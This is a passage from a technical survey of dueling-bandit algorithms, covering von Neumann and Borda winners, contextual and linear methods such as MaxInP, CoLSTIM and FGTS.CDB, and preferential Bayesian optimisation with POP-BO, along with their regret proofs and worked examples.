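where Δ_j is the winner's chance of beating j minus one half. This was the first bound under the Condorcet assumption with neither squared gaps nor a constant that grows like K². In the Bradley–Terry example it gives about 47 ln T, compared with 125 ln T for RUCB's guarantee and 2.6 ln T for the lower bound of Komiyama and colleagues. It holds for the expected regret only, and a result by Auer and Chiang rules out a version that is optimal in both settings with high probability.

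In simulations with ten options, Versatile-DB generally had lower regret than RUCB, RMED and Double Thompson Sampling, although Double Thompson Sampling came close in some cases. Versatile-DB also did best when Saha and Gaillard flipped 20% or 40% of the answers at random. They also show that the algorithm doesn't need a second learner, which only makes the proof easier. A single learner has the same guarantee if it picks both options by drawing twice, independently, from its own distribution.

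### The preference table as a game

Two competing learners are just one way of finding the best option if the answers reflect an underlying utility, but if preferences form a cycle, the game between the learners is needed to define "best". Cycles can arise even when each user's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

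Take an uneven cycle in which A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.7 and C beats A with 0.8. Whichever option the learner settles on, another one beats it. Showing A twice incurs a regret of 0.3 per duel against C, showing C twice incurs 0.2 against B, and showing B twice incurs 0.1 against A. But suppose the learner draws A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. The last row of the table gives this mixture's chance of winning:

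| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Mixture (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mixture beats A, for instance, with probability 1/3 · 0.5 + 1/2 · 0.4 + 1/6 · 0.8 = 0.5. No option beats the mixture more than half the time, so it is a *von Neumann winner*. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term. In a cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. C has the largest winning margin, but it gets the smallest weight because the margin between A and B is only 0.1.

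Such a mixture exists for every preference table. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose an option, possibly at random, and the player whose option wins the duel wins the game. The game is *zero-sum* because one player's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it has a value v such that the first player has a mixture that wins with probability at least v against any choice, and the second has a mixture that keeps the first player's probability of winning to at most v. Both players choose from the same options under the same rules, so swapping them changes nothing, and v must equal 1 − v. The value is therefore one half, and the first player's mixture is a von Neumann winner.

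If there is a Condorcet winner, always playing it is the only von Neumann winner. Any other mixture sometimes draws a different option, which is more likely than not to lose to the Condorcet winner. When the mixture draws the Condorcet winner itself, it only ties, so overall it loses to the Condorcet winner more often than it wins.

Sparring finds the von Neumann winner without solving the game explicitly. Low regret against every fixed k means that k beats the options shown during the run only slightly more than half the time on average. The frequencies with which the learners showed each option therefore form an approximate von Neumann winner. For the three-option cycle and a million duels, Versatile-DB's bound implies that no option beats this average mixture with probability above 0.507. (The later algorithm MaxMinLCB also treats a duel as a game, but its players move one after the other.)

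How often the mixture is needed depends on the data. Zoghi and colleagues nearly always found a Condorcet winner among their ranking formulas. Dudík and colleagues drew subsets from 136 ranking formulas and simulated users looking for general information on a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. In more than a million preference tables, no mixture gave weight to more than five options, and most used one or three. The von Neumann winner is also the goal in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), where the players are language models.

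### Optimism without a best option

The learner can also use confidence bounds to play this game. In *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021) adapt a method from research on multi-step games. The learner computes an upper confidence bound on the chance that each option beats each other option. It then finds a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over pairs in which neither player could raise the upper bound on its chance of winning by switching to one fixed option. The learner can find this distribution by solving a set of linear inequalities, and it draws the pair to duel from it.

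Let (x, x') be the pair drawn and k any option. On average over the draw, and provided that the bounds hold:

1. The true chance that k beats x is at most its upper bound.
2. That upper bound is at most the upper bound on x' beating x, because otherwise the player who chose x' would gain by switching to k.
3. By the same reasoning, the chance that k beats x' is at most the upper bound on x beating x'.

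Adding the two inequalities, subtracting 1 and halving shows that the expected regret of the round is at most half the expected width of the confidence interval for the pair. The conclusion is the same as for GP-UCB, but the proof uses the equilibrium condition instead of the comparison with x*. The total regret is of order K√T · log(KT). Sparring's regret grows more slowly with K, but Saha and Krishnamurthy argue that estimates of win probabilities are easier to extend to problems where the best option depends on the situation.

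### Contexts and policies

A search engine should adapt its rankings to each user. In a *contextual* dueling bandit, the learner sees a *context*, such as the query and some facts about the user, before picking two options. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an option to every context. Dudík and colleagues give the learner a set Π of policies, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and treat each policy as a single option. Two policies duel by each choosing an option for the same random context. The von Neumann winner is then a random mixture of policies that no policy in Π beats more than half the time.

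Their regret has the same form as dueling regret, apart from a factor of two, but replaces the fixed option k with the option a policy would have chosen in that round's context. They take the maximum over all policies in Π. The regret against a mixture of policies is an average of the regrets against its members, so it cannot exceed this maximum.

The first algorithm, SparringEXP4.P, runs two copies of the adversarial bandit algorithm Exp4.P against each other. Its regret is of order √(KT · ln(|Π|/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, even if an adversary picks the contexts and preferences. Computation is a bigger obstacle than regret, because each copy stores and updates a weight for every policy. If each policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, there can be 2^1000 policies. In that case ln|Π| is only about 693, but no computer could store the weights.

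The other two algorithms avoid the list of weights by assuming a *classification oracle*, a subroutine that finds the policy in Π with the lowest total loss, given the loss of every option in a series of past contexts. Ordinary classification software does roughly this. The learner first shows random pairs and records the answers. Two simulated players then compete on the recorded data, using the oracle to find good replies, and the learner draws both options from the resulting mixture for the rest of the run. The regret rises to order T^(2/3), and the number of oracle calls grows like T^(4/3), or 100 million calls for a million duels, ignoring other factors. Dudík and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve √T.

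Saha and Krishnamurthy's main algorithm, *MinMaxDB*, does so under two assumptions. The first, *realizability*, is that the learner's class of functions includes the true one, which gives the average win probabilities for each context. The second is that the learner has a regression method that predicts duel results in sequence, with a total squared error at most Reg(T) above that of the best function in the class.

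In each round, MinMaxDB asks the regression method for a full table of predicted win probabilities in the current context. It then looks for probabilities p that satisfy, for every option i,

[2 · P̂(i beats p) − 1] + 2 / (γ · p_i) ≤ 5K / γ,

and draws both options independently from p. Here P̂(i beats p) is the predicted chance that i beats a random draw from p, and γ controls exploration. The first term is large if i would beat the mixture, and the second is large if the learner rarely shows i. The learner can therefore neglect an option only if the predictions have it losing clearly. If the predicted table were the uneven cycle above, the von Neumann winner would meet the condition exactly as it stands. In the Bradley–Terry example with γ = 1,000, B could fall to about 0.8% of draws and C to about 0.3%, with A taking the rest.

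The *best-response regret* is at most √(5K · T · Reg(T)) once T is large enough. This measure is stricter than policy regret because the opponent may choose a new best reply to the learner's mixture in every round instead of following one policy throughout. Apart from the regression, the running time per round is polynomial in K. Without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear best-response regret. Saha and Krishnamurthy argue that the known efficient techniques would fail without this assumption even for policy regret, since they rely on accurate estimates of every policy's regret, which are hard to obtain from duels.

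### The Borda winner and changing preferences

Preferences can also change over time, as tastes in films do with the hour of the day. Versatile-DB's √(KT) bound covers such changes if the goal is to do as well as the best fixed option. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) had studied a different goal, based on the *Borda winner*, in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*. An option's *Borda score* is its chance of beating a rival drawn uniformly at random, and the Borda winner has the highest total score over the run. A Borda winner always exists, whereas requiring the same option to be the Condorcet winner in every round would rule out many of the changes the model is supposed to allow.

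Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, draws both options from one distribution that always gives every option some chance of being chosen. It estimates Borda scores by dividing each win by the product of the two options' selection probabilities, so that rarely chosen opponents count as much as frequent ones. The regret, measured in Borda scores, is of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) up to logarithms, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. For ten options and a million duels, K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is about 21,500, while √(KT) is about 3,200.

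This higher regret comes from the Borda goal, not from the changes in preferences. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, but A beats a weak option C with probability 0.9 and B beats C with probability 0.8. A's Borda score is 0.7 and B's is 0.65, but duels between A and B can't reveal the difference. The learner has to keep including C in duels even after C is clearly weak, and each duel between A and C adds 0.275 to the Borda regret. Under the von Neumann goal, A and B are equally good, so the learner doesn't need to separate them.

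The two goals can also favour different options. In Wu and Liu's example, the Condorcet winner beats each other option only narrowly. With ten options, it would have a Borda score of 0.501, while the runner-up, which always beats the other eight, would have 0.944. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* argues that in such cases the Borda winner can reflect the underlying preferences better and is less sensitive to estimation errors.

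Dudík and colleagues object that copies of an option can change the Borda winner. In the uneven cycle, B and C tie with Borda scores of 0.55. Adding a duplicate of A raises C to 0.63 and lowers B to 0.50, while adding a duplicate of C instead puts B ahead, 0.60 to 0.53. The von Neumann winner would only split the original's weight between the copies. This matters most for sets of policies, where many members may behave identically. The Borda score makes sense if the rivals are a fair sample of what users would otherwise see, but if the set depends on arbitrary choices an engineer made in writing the policies, the winner depends on them too.

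### More options per round and more steps per decision

In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, the learner shows m options at once and sees only which one wins. For the Condorcet goal, its *MetaDueling* method fills the m places with copies of just two options, chosen by an algorithm such as Versatile-DB. Some of the competition is then between identical copies, which pulls each option's chance of winning towards one half. With four places, an option that would win 70% of ordinary duels wins 63% of the time. Every margin over one half is multiplied by the same factor, which is at least one half, so Versatile-DB's guarantees carry over with larger constants. The extra places give no more information than an ordinary duel. However, matching lower bounds show that a better use of them could improve only the constants under the paper's model of choice, in which the winner depends on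 averaged pairwise preferences.

For the Borda goal, a second algorithm, *SA-MiDEX*, first assumes that preferences are fixed. It tests all pairs, drops options with low scores, and keeps checking whether new results fit the old ones. If they don't, it switches permanently to a method like Dueling-EXP3. The opening tests take many rounds, about 22,000 out of a million when there are ten options. For multi-way choices, finding an algorithm that handles fixed and changing preferences equally well when the fixed ones form a cycle remains an open problem.

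Showing a pair can also affect what happens next, as when a recommendation changes what a user looks for afterwards. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) study this in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*. Each of T episodes has H steps, and at each step the learner is in one of S states, shows a pair and moves to a new state that may depend on the pair. For the Borda goal, the best possible regret is of order (H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when T is large enough, up to logarithmic factors. With one step per episode, this is the rate of Saha and colleagues. The regret is larger by a factor of H^(1/3), or 2 for episodes of eight steps, than it would be if the pair had no effect on the next state. This is because an informative duel may lead to bad states for the rest of the episode, so the regret it adds can grow with H.

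The link between pairs and states also rules out Dueling-EXP3's method of drawing the two options independently. A learner that shows A against A half the time and B against B half the time never shows A against B. Independent draws with the same frequencies would show that pair in half of all rounds, and it might lead to a different state. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore choose probabilities for whole pairs and reserve a small share for uniformly random pairs, which they use to estimate the Borda scores. They leave the Condorcet and von Neumann goals in this setting to future work.

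## Maximum-Informative-Pair: comparing the two contenders we know least about

A shop with a million products cannot keep a table of wins for every pair, but it knows some features of each product, such as price, weight and colour. If those features determine how much customers like a product, a duel between two products is also evidence about all the others. Saha designed Maximum-Informative-Pair (*MaxInP*) for this case. In each round, the algorithm drops the options that clearly lose to some rival, then compares the two remaining options whose utility gap is most uncertain.

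The available options may change from round to round, for instance because each customer brings a new context. The best option, x*, is then the best one available in that round.

### Learning weights from feature differences

Describe each option by a vector x of d features, and suppose that its utility is a weighted sum of them, f(x) = θ·x, with unknown weights θ. The utility gap between x and x' is then θ·z, where z = x − x', and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

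P(x beats x') = s(θ·z).

This is logistic regression on feature differences. Anything the two options have in common cancels out. The learner estimates θ by maximum likelihood with a penalty, as before, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives an equation for the estimate θ̂:

Σ [y − s(θ̂·z)]·z = λθ̂.

Each answer pulls the estimate along its own difference vector z, and a surprising answer pulls harder.

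The three options from the first section fit this form with two features. If A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and θ = (1, 0.5), the utilities are again 1, 0.5 and −1. Suppose A has won 9 of 10 duels with C, and B has not yet appeared. The difference A − C is (2, 0), so these duels give information only about the first weight. With λ = 1 the estimate of θ is (0.89, 0), and B's estimated utility is 0 because there is no evidence about the second weight.

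### The confidence ellipsoid

The learner keeps track of which directions the duels have covered in a matrix, V = λI + Σ zzᵀ. The *width* of a pair is

w(x, x') = √(zᵀV⁻¹z),

which is large if few duels have pointed in the direction of z. In the example, the width is 0.31 for A and C but 1.01 for A and B. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, bound the error of the estimate as follows, for feature vectors of length at most 1 and weights θ of length at most S.

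1. Each answer y equals its expected value s(θ·z) plus random noise ε. At the true θ, the derivative of the loss is therefore −Σ ε·z + λθ, which contains only the noise and the penalty.
2. At the estimate θ̂, the derivative is zero (or θ̂ lies on the edge of the allowed region, which does no harm to the argument).
3. Between the two points the derivative changes at a rate of at least V/κ, because each duel adds s'(θ·z)·zzᵀ to the curvature of the loss and the slope s' is never below 1/κ. A small derivative at θ therefore means that θ̂ is near θ.
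4. The noise terms largely cancel. With probability at least 1 − δ, their sum, measured relative to V, is at most ½√(d·log(1 + 4n/(λd)) + 2·log(1/δ)) for every number of duels n.

Together these steps give

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ) ≤ β², with β = κ·[½√(d·log(1 + 4n/(λd)) + 2·log(1/δ)) + S√λ].

The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in the directions the duels have covered and long in the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated gap between any two options is off by at most β·w(x, x'). The curvature constant κ enters the analysis only at step 3.

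### One round of MaxInP

1. The learner computes θ̂ and V from the past duels.
2. It keeps every option x for which θ̂·(x − y) + β·w(x, y) is at least zero for all rivals y. These are the plausible maximisers.
3. It shows the two plausible maximisers with the largest width. If only one is left, it shows that option against itself.

Saha's original version has no penalty and instead begins with enough random duels to make V invertible.

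In the example with β = 1.5, C's estimated gap to A is −1.78 and the allowance for error is 0.47, so C drops out. B's gap to A is −0.89 with an allowance of 1.52, so B stays, and the learner compares A with B. The duel reduces their width from 1.01 to 0.71, whichever wins.

The value 1.5 is much smaller than the theory requires. With S equal to the true length of θ and a 5% error level, the formula gives a β of about 33. C would then stay in the set until it had met A about 360 times, even if the estimated gap were exactly right. Experimenters therefore shrink the allowance. Deb and colleagues multiplied β by 0.02 when they ran MaxInP, so the algorithm's guarantee no longer applied.

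### The regret proof

Assume that the ellipsoid contains the true θ in every round, and let w_t be the width of the pair that the learner shows in round t.

1. *The best option stays in the set.* For any rival y, the quantity θ̂·(x* − y) + β·w(x*, y) is at least the true gap f(x*) − f(y), which is never negative.
2. *Every option in the set is close to the best one.* If x is in the set, it passed the test against x*, so θ̂·(x* − x) ≤ β·w(x*, x). The true gap exceeds the estimated gap by at most β·w(x*, x) again. Hence f(x*) − f(x) ≤ 2β·w(x*, x).
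3. *The learner showed the widest pair.* Both x* and x are in the set, so w(x*, x) ≤ w_t. Hence f(x*) − f(x) ≤ 2β·w_t for both of the options shown, and the utility regret of the round is at most 2β·w_t.
4. *The widths add up slowly.* A duel of width w multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + w², and over T duels the determinant can grow by a factor of at most (1 + 4T/(λd))^d. The sum of log(1 + w_t²) is therefore at most d·log(1 + 4T/(λd)). If λ is at least 4, no width exceeds 1, and w² is then at most 2·log(1 + w²). (Smaller values of λ only change the constants.) Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more, the widths add up to at most √(2dT·log(1 + 4T/(λd))).

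Step 3 removes the unknown best option, x*, from the bound. Before this step the bound contains w(x*, x), which the learner cannot compute, and afterwards it contains only the width of the pair shown. Choosing the widest pair makes this possible, just as choosing the option with the highest upper bound removes x* from the proof for GP-UCB. The learner must choose the pair from within the set because the widest of all possible pairs might consist of two hopeless options, and its width would then not limit the regret.

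β grows like κ√d and the widths add up to about √(dT), so the total regret is of order κ·d·√T, up to logarithmic factors. The determinant in step 4 is another form of the linear kernel's information gain, because the sum of log(1 + w_t²) is twice the information that the duels provide in that model.

### How loose the bound is, and a way to save √d

For ten features, a 5% error level and utilities between 0 and 1, Saha's version of the bound exceeds the maximum possible regret of one unit per duel until about 90 million duels. Most of this comes from κ, which is about 57 under her assumptions. GINOP and SI-CDB keep κ out of the leading term. In her simulations with 50 options and ten features, MaxInP still had lower regret than RUCB and two methods based on Thompson sampling within at most a few thousand duels.

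Saha's second algorithm, *Sta'D*, lowers the bound to order κ·√(dT·log K) for K options per round. It works in stages, with an allowance that halves at each stage. If some surviving pair is still too uncertain for the current stage, the learner compares that pair and records the result under that stage. Otherwise it drops the options that trail another by more than the allowance and moves to the next stage. Once every pair is estimated to within 1/√T, it compares the estimated best option with its strongest challenger.

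The separate files remove the factor √d. Within a stage, the choice of pairs does not depend on that stage's answers, so the answers are independent of one another. The learner then needs error bounds only for the finite list of pairs on offer, which introduces a factor of √(log K), whereas the ellipsoid covers every direction in d-dimensional space. In Saha's tests, Sta'D overtook MaxInP as the number of features grew, but she notes that MaxInP often works better in practice.

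### A greedy first option and an exploratory second

Early in a run, when almost every option could plausibly be the best, MaxInP may show two poor ones. A different design always shows one option that looks good and uses the other to explore. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) uses this design in its algorithm, *CoLSTIM*.

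CoLSTIM adds random noise to the estimated utility of each option, scaled by how uncertain that estimate is, and shows the option with the highest total. The noise has the same distribution as the noise in the judge's perception of utility (Gumbel under Bradley–Terry), so the algorithm imitates the judge's choice. The second option is the toughest challenger to the first option x, meaning the x' that maximises θ̂·(x' − x) + β·w(x', x). Bengs and colleagues cap the noise and note that their guarantee holds however low the cap is. With a very low cap, the first choice is essentially greedy, and all the exploration comes from the choice of challenger.

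The proof is short when the first option x is exactly greedy, meaning that it has the highest estimated utility. By the choice of the challenger x',

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ θ̂·(x' − x) + β·w(x', x) ≤ β·w(x', x).

The first inequality holds because x* was also available as a challenger, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than x. Similar reasoning shows that the challenger's shortfall is at most 2β·w(x', x). This is RUCB's argument with widths in place of counts, and it needs no set of plausible maximisers. CoLSTIM's bound is of order κ·d·√T·log T, or κ·√d·√T·log T if the duels cover all directions well.

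CoLSTIM is also faster, because it searches only for one challenger, while MaxInP searches all pairs (1,225 for 50 options). In the tests by Bengs and colleagues, choosing pairs took CoLSTIM about 7 seconds per run and MaxInP about 160. CoLSTIM also had the lowest regret in every setting that matched its assumptions, while MaxInP barely beat random choice. MaxInP's poor result seems inconsistent with Saha's findings. Bengs and colleagues had to guess the size of MaxInP's allowance for error because Saha had not reported hers, and too large an allowance would keep poor options in the set for the whole run.

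*Information-directed sampling* fixes the greedy option and measures how much the learner would learn from each possible opponent per unit of regret. *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (Kirschner and Krause, 2021) develops a version for measuring devices whose readings drift or recalibrate, so that only differences between readings are meaningful. The feedback is therefore a noisy value of the utility gap, rather than the yes or no that a Bradley–Terry judge would give.

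Let g be the largest amount by which the greedy option could plausibly fall short of the best, and let D(x) be g plus the estimated gap between the greedy option and x. The algorithm picks an opponent x and a probability p that minimise

[(1 − p)·g + p·D(x)]² / (p·log(1 + w²)),

where w is the width of the pair. The numerator is a squared estimate of regret, and the denominator measures the expected information. With probability p the learner compares the greedy option with x, and otherwise it shows the greedy option against itself. For the example with β = 1.5, g is 0.63, the best opponent for A is B, and p is 0.71. The learner would therefore compare A with B in 71% of such rounds and settle for A against A in the rest.

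The regret is of order d·√T up to logarithms for linear utilities. There is no κ, because the readings are already on the scale of utility. If the best option leads by at least Δ, a second bound of order d²·(log T)²/Δ applies. The method also works with kernels, and Kirschner and Krause describe it as the first efficient kernel algorithm for duels with a guarantee on total regret. (Kernel versions of these rules later serve as baselines for MaxMinLCB.)

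### Two independent draws

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) presents an algorithm, *FGTS.CDB*, that does not use widths. It draws two weight vectors independently from distributions that favour weights compatible with past answers, then shows the best option under each draw. While there is little evidence, the two draws differ and so do the options.

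Ordinary Thompson sampling can explore too little in the worst case. FGTS.CDB therefore adds a "feel-good" bonus to each distribution, favouring weights that make some option much better than the opponent in past duels. The bonus for the first draw subtracts the utility of the second option, and vice versa. Because the draws are independent, this subtraction cancels a cross term that would otherwise invalidate the proof. The expected regret is of order d·√T, up to logarithmic factors.

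A continuous space poses no special difficulty, since the learner makes each choice by maximising a single linear function. Drawing from the two distributions is harder and requires an approximate method such as Langevin Monte Carlo, a random walk that drifts towards likely weights. Li and colleagues report that their algorithm had much lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM and two other methods on synthetic data.

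| Algorithm | How it chooses the pair | Regret, up to logarithms and κ |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Widest pair of plausible maximisers | d√T |
| Sta'D | Any pair too uncertain for the current stage | √(dT·log K) |
| CoLSTIM | Nearly greedy option and its toughest challenger | d√T |
| Information-directed sampling | Greedy option and the opponent with the best ratio of regret to information, or the greedy option twice | d√T, for noisy utility gaps |
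| FGTS.CDB | Best option under each of two random draws | d√T |

### What no algorithm can beat

Saha proves a lower bound by using a dueling algorithm to solve an ordinary linear bandit whose scores carry Gumbel noise. He plays the two options of each duel one after the other and feeds the algorithm which one scored higher. The difference between two Gumbel noises has the sigmoid as its distribution function, so these comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A dueling algorithm with very low regret would therefore violate a known lower bound for the linear bandit, so dueling regret must be at least of order √(dT).

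Bengs and colleagues directly prove a lower bound of order d√T for problems in which each feature lies between −1 and 1. (Li and colleagues credit this rate to Saha, but her theorem gives √(dT).) If the whole feature vector has length at most 1, as the guarantees for MaxInP and CoLSTIM assume, the lower bound by Bengs and colleagues also becomes √(dT). The d√T upper bounds are then larger than the lower bound by a factor of √d, ignoring logarithms. For a moderate number of options, Sta'D closes this gap up to logarithms.

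Their limit applies even to weak regret. Wang and Ding's constant bound on weak regret relies on a fixed set of options with clear gaps. When the options change and the gaps may be tiny, counting only the regret of the better option in each duel does not improve the worst-case rate.

Easier problems can still allow lower regret. Di and co-authors (2023) proved a tighter regret bound for VACDB, an elimination algorithm, and this bound depends on the variance of the answers. A duel that the favourite wins with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even match and 0.105 for A against C. Under Bradley–Terry the reduction in regret is probably modest, because a good learner soon shows mostly nearly even matches, whose variance is close to the maximum.

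### The cost of a safe baseline

A company that already has an acceptable recommendation system may not want a learner to show its customers two bad options. In October 2026, Deb and colleagues worked out how much worse a learner performs when this is ruled out. They score each option by its chance of beating the best one. They then add up the score of the better option in each duel so far, and require this total to be at least 1 − α times what the existing system's choice would have scored over the same rounds.

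With ordinary rewards, a learner can meet such a requirement by checking a cautious running total of the utility it has delivered. Duels don't reveal absolute utility, so the same test can fail badly. In an example from Deb and colleagues, one feature has the same value for every option. It cancels out of every comparison, so the learner can never confirm the utility it contributes. Every available pair is safe, but with α = 0.05 the test sends the learner back to the baseline in at least 47.5% of rounds forever, and regret grows linearly.

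Their algorithm, *MaxInP-BC*, uses the gap between each option and the best one. By step 3 of the regret proof, both options in the widest pair fall short of the best by at most 2β·w_t, so the better one scores at least ½ − β·w_t/2. The learner adds up these guaranteed scores and shows the pair only if the total stays high enough. Otherwise, it keeps the duel safe by showing the baseline option, paired with the plausible maximiser from which it would learn most.

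The regret is still of order κ·d·√T, plus a term that does not grow with T. This term is of order κ²·d²/α², multiplied by factors that depend on the quality of the baseline, so halving α quadruples it. In simulations with ten features, 50 options and α = 0.05, plain MaxInP fell to 84% of the baseline's cumulative score and violated the requirement for about the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of plain MaxInP. Both used shrunken allowances, so the theorem does not guarantee this safety.

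### The cost of repeatable runs

A single different answer can make two runs of the same algorithm compare different pairs from then on, which makes the result hard to audit. In *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) require that two runs with the same random seed but new answers compare the same sequence of pairs with probability at least 1 − ρ.

The linear algorithm, *RepMaxInP*, updates its estimate only when the determinant of V has grown by a factor of e, which happens about d times, up to logarithmic factors. It then rounds the estimate to a grid positioned at random using the shared seed. Two runs with slightly different estimates usually round to the same grid point and so keep choosing the same pairs. But the grid must be coarse for this to be likely at every update, and the confidence ellipsoid must widen by a factor of about d²/ρ to allow for the rounding.

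The regret bound therefore rises from d·√T to d³·√T/ρ, with the same dependence on κ. For ten features and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,000 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nobody has yet proved a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm may avoid much of this increase.

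## POP-BO: challenging the previous choice in a continuous space

Comfort rises as a cold room warms up and falls once it gets too hot, so a linear function of temperature cannot describe it. A kernel model can, but the learner then has to choose each pair of temperatures to compare from infinitely many. When scores are available, the standard method is *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next point. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) adapted this method to duels.

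### Early rules without guarantees

González and colleagues fit the Gaussian process to pairs, so the model predicts the chance that the first option beats the second. The learner averages this chance over all possible opponents and reports the option with the highest average. This average, which they call the soft-Copeland score, extends the Borda score to a continuous space. If the answers are based on an underlying utility, the option with the highest utility also has the highest average.

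González and colleagues tried three rules for choosing a pair. *Pure exploration* shows the pair whose win probability is most uncertain. This differs from choosing the pair whose result is hardest to predict, because an even match stays unpredictable however often the learner repeats it. *Copeland expected improvement* shows the pair expected to most increase the highest average chance of winning. The learner must refit the model for both possible answers to every pair it considers, which was so slow that they ran this rule only on a one-dimensional problem. *Dueling Thompson sampling* draws one function from the model, takes its best option, and pairs it with the opponent against which its chance of winning is most uncertain.

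Dueling Thompson sampling did best on all four test functions in runs of 200 duels. It also beat a 2010 method by Eric Brochu that chooses duels greedily. On a two-dimensional grid, Sparring needed about 4,000 duels to nearly converge, because it learned about each grid point separately. González and colleagues left the theory to future work.

In *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) then proved what they describe as the first bound on total regret for preferential Bayesian optimisation. Their algorithm, *POP-BO*, assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a utility with norm at most M under a known kernel.

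### The likelihood-ratio confidence set

POP-BO uses the same kind of confidence set as Ben Yahmed and colleagues. A function's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability it gives to all the answers so far. The confidence set contains every function with norm at most M whose log-likelihood is within β₁ of the best fit's. If A has won 62 of 100 duels with B and β₁ is 3, the set allows A's utility minus B's to be anything from about −0.01 to 1.01.

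The margin must be large enough to keep the true utility f in the set. Xu and colleagues first consider a single wrong function. Its lead over f in log-likelihood is a sum with one term per duel, and the expected value of each term is zero or less, because no function explains the answers better on average than the true one. Each term differs from its expected value by at most 4M. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a sum of t such deviations rarely exceeds a multiple of M√t. To deal with all wrong functions at once, the proof picks N functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them, and applies the inequality to each. The resulting margin is

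β₁ = M·√(32·t·log(π²t²N / (6δ))) + C·ε·t,

where δ is the error level and C is a constant. Setting ε to 1/T keeps the last term small.

This margin is too wide to be useful in a short run. The log-likelihoods of two functions in the class can differ by at most 2M per duel. At a 5% error level, β₁ is larger than 2M·t for each of the first 100 duels, even if N is 1, so the set excludes no functions in that time. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues instead used √t by default, which is 10 after 100 duels, but their guarantee does not cover that choice.

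### Choosing a challenger for the last point

In each round, POP-BO keeps the newest point from the previous duel as the reference, whether it won or lost. It then searches over all options x and all functions g in the confidence set for the largest value of

g(x) − g(reference).

The maximising x is the challenger, and the maximum is its *optimistic advantage*. (MultiSBM also carries one option over from each duel to the next.)

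Suppose A was the last point shown and has won 62 of 100 duels with B, while C is untried. Let the norm bound be 2, keep the margin at 3, and use a kernel that treats the three options as unrelated. B's optimistic advantage over A is only 0.01. C's is 2.45, because only the norm bound limits it, so C is the challenger. If C loses, it still becomes the next reference. A now has an optimistic advantage of 2.79 over C, and B has one of 2.45, so the learner compares A with C again. C must lose to A five times in a row before the confidence set rules out C being better than A.

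Each point therefore appears in two consecutive duels, first as challenger and then as reference. Apart from the first and last points, the references add the same regret as the challengers, so the proof only has to bound the challengers' regret. Reusing a point can also save money. For example, if someone in an office remembers the previous temperature, the next duel needs only one new setting.

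### From functions to a list of numbers

The search for a challenger is over an infinite-dimensional space of functions, but most of a function's shape doesn't matter. The likelihood depends only on the function's values at the points already shown, of which there are t + 1 after t duels because each duel adds one new point. The optimistic advantage also depends on its value at the candidate x.

By the *representer theorem*, the smallest squared norm of any function that passes through a given list of values z is zᵀK⁻¹z, where K is the matrix of kernel values between the points. A function within the norm bound can therefore take these values exactly when zᵀK⁻¹z ≤ M². For a fixed x, the learner chooses t + 2 values (32 after 30 duels) to maximise the difference between two of them, subject to this condition and the likelihood condition.

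This problem is convex, because the objective is linear, the norm condition describes an ellipsoid, and the log-likelihood is a concave function of the values. A standard solver can therefore find the global maximum. The search over x is generally not convex. Xu and colleagues suggest a grid search in low dimensions. Otherwise, they suggest using a solver that adjusts x and the values together from several random starting points, though this may miss the best challenger.

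### Where the exponent comes from

Let x be the challenger, x' the reference and g the function that gave x its optimistic advantage. The regret proof has four steps, which assume that f is in the confidence set.

1. The challenger's shortfall f(x*) − f(x) equals [f(x*) − f(x')] − [f(x) − f(x')].
2. The learner could have chosen x* and f, so f(x*) − f(x') is at most g(x) − g(x').
3. The shortfall is therefore at most the error of g on the gap between x and x', which is at most 2(2M + √(β/λ))·σ(x, x'). Here β limits the total squared error of g on past duels, and λ is a positive constant.
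4. The uncertainties σ add up to at most √(4(T + 2)·γ_T).

As in RUCB and CoLSTIM, the learner never has to identify x*, because x* was available as a challenger. The total regret is of order √(β·γ_T·T).

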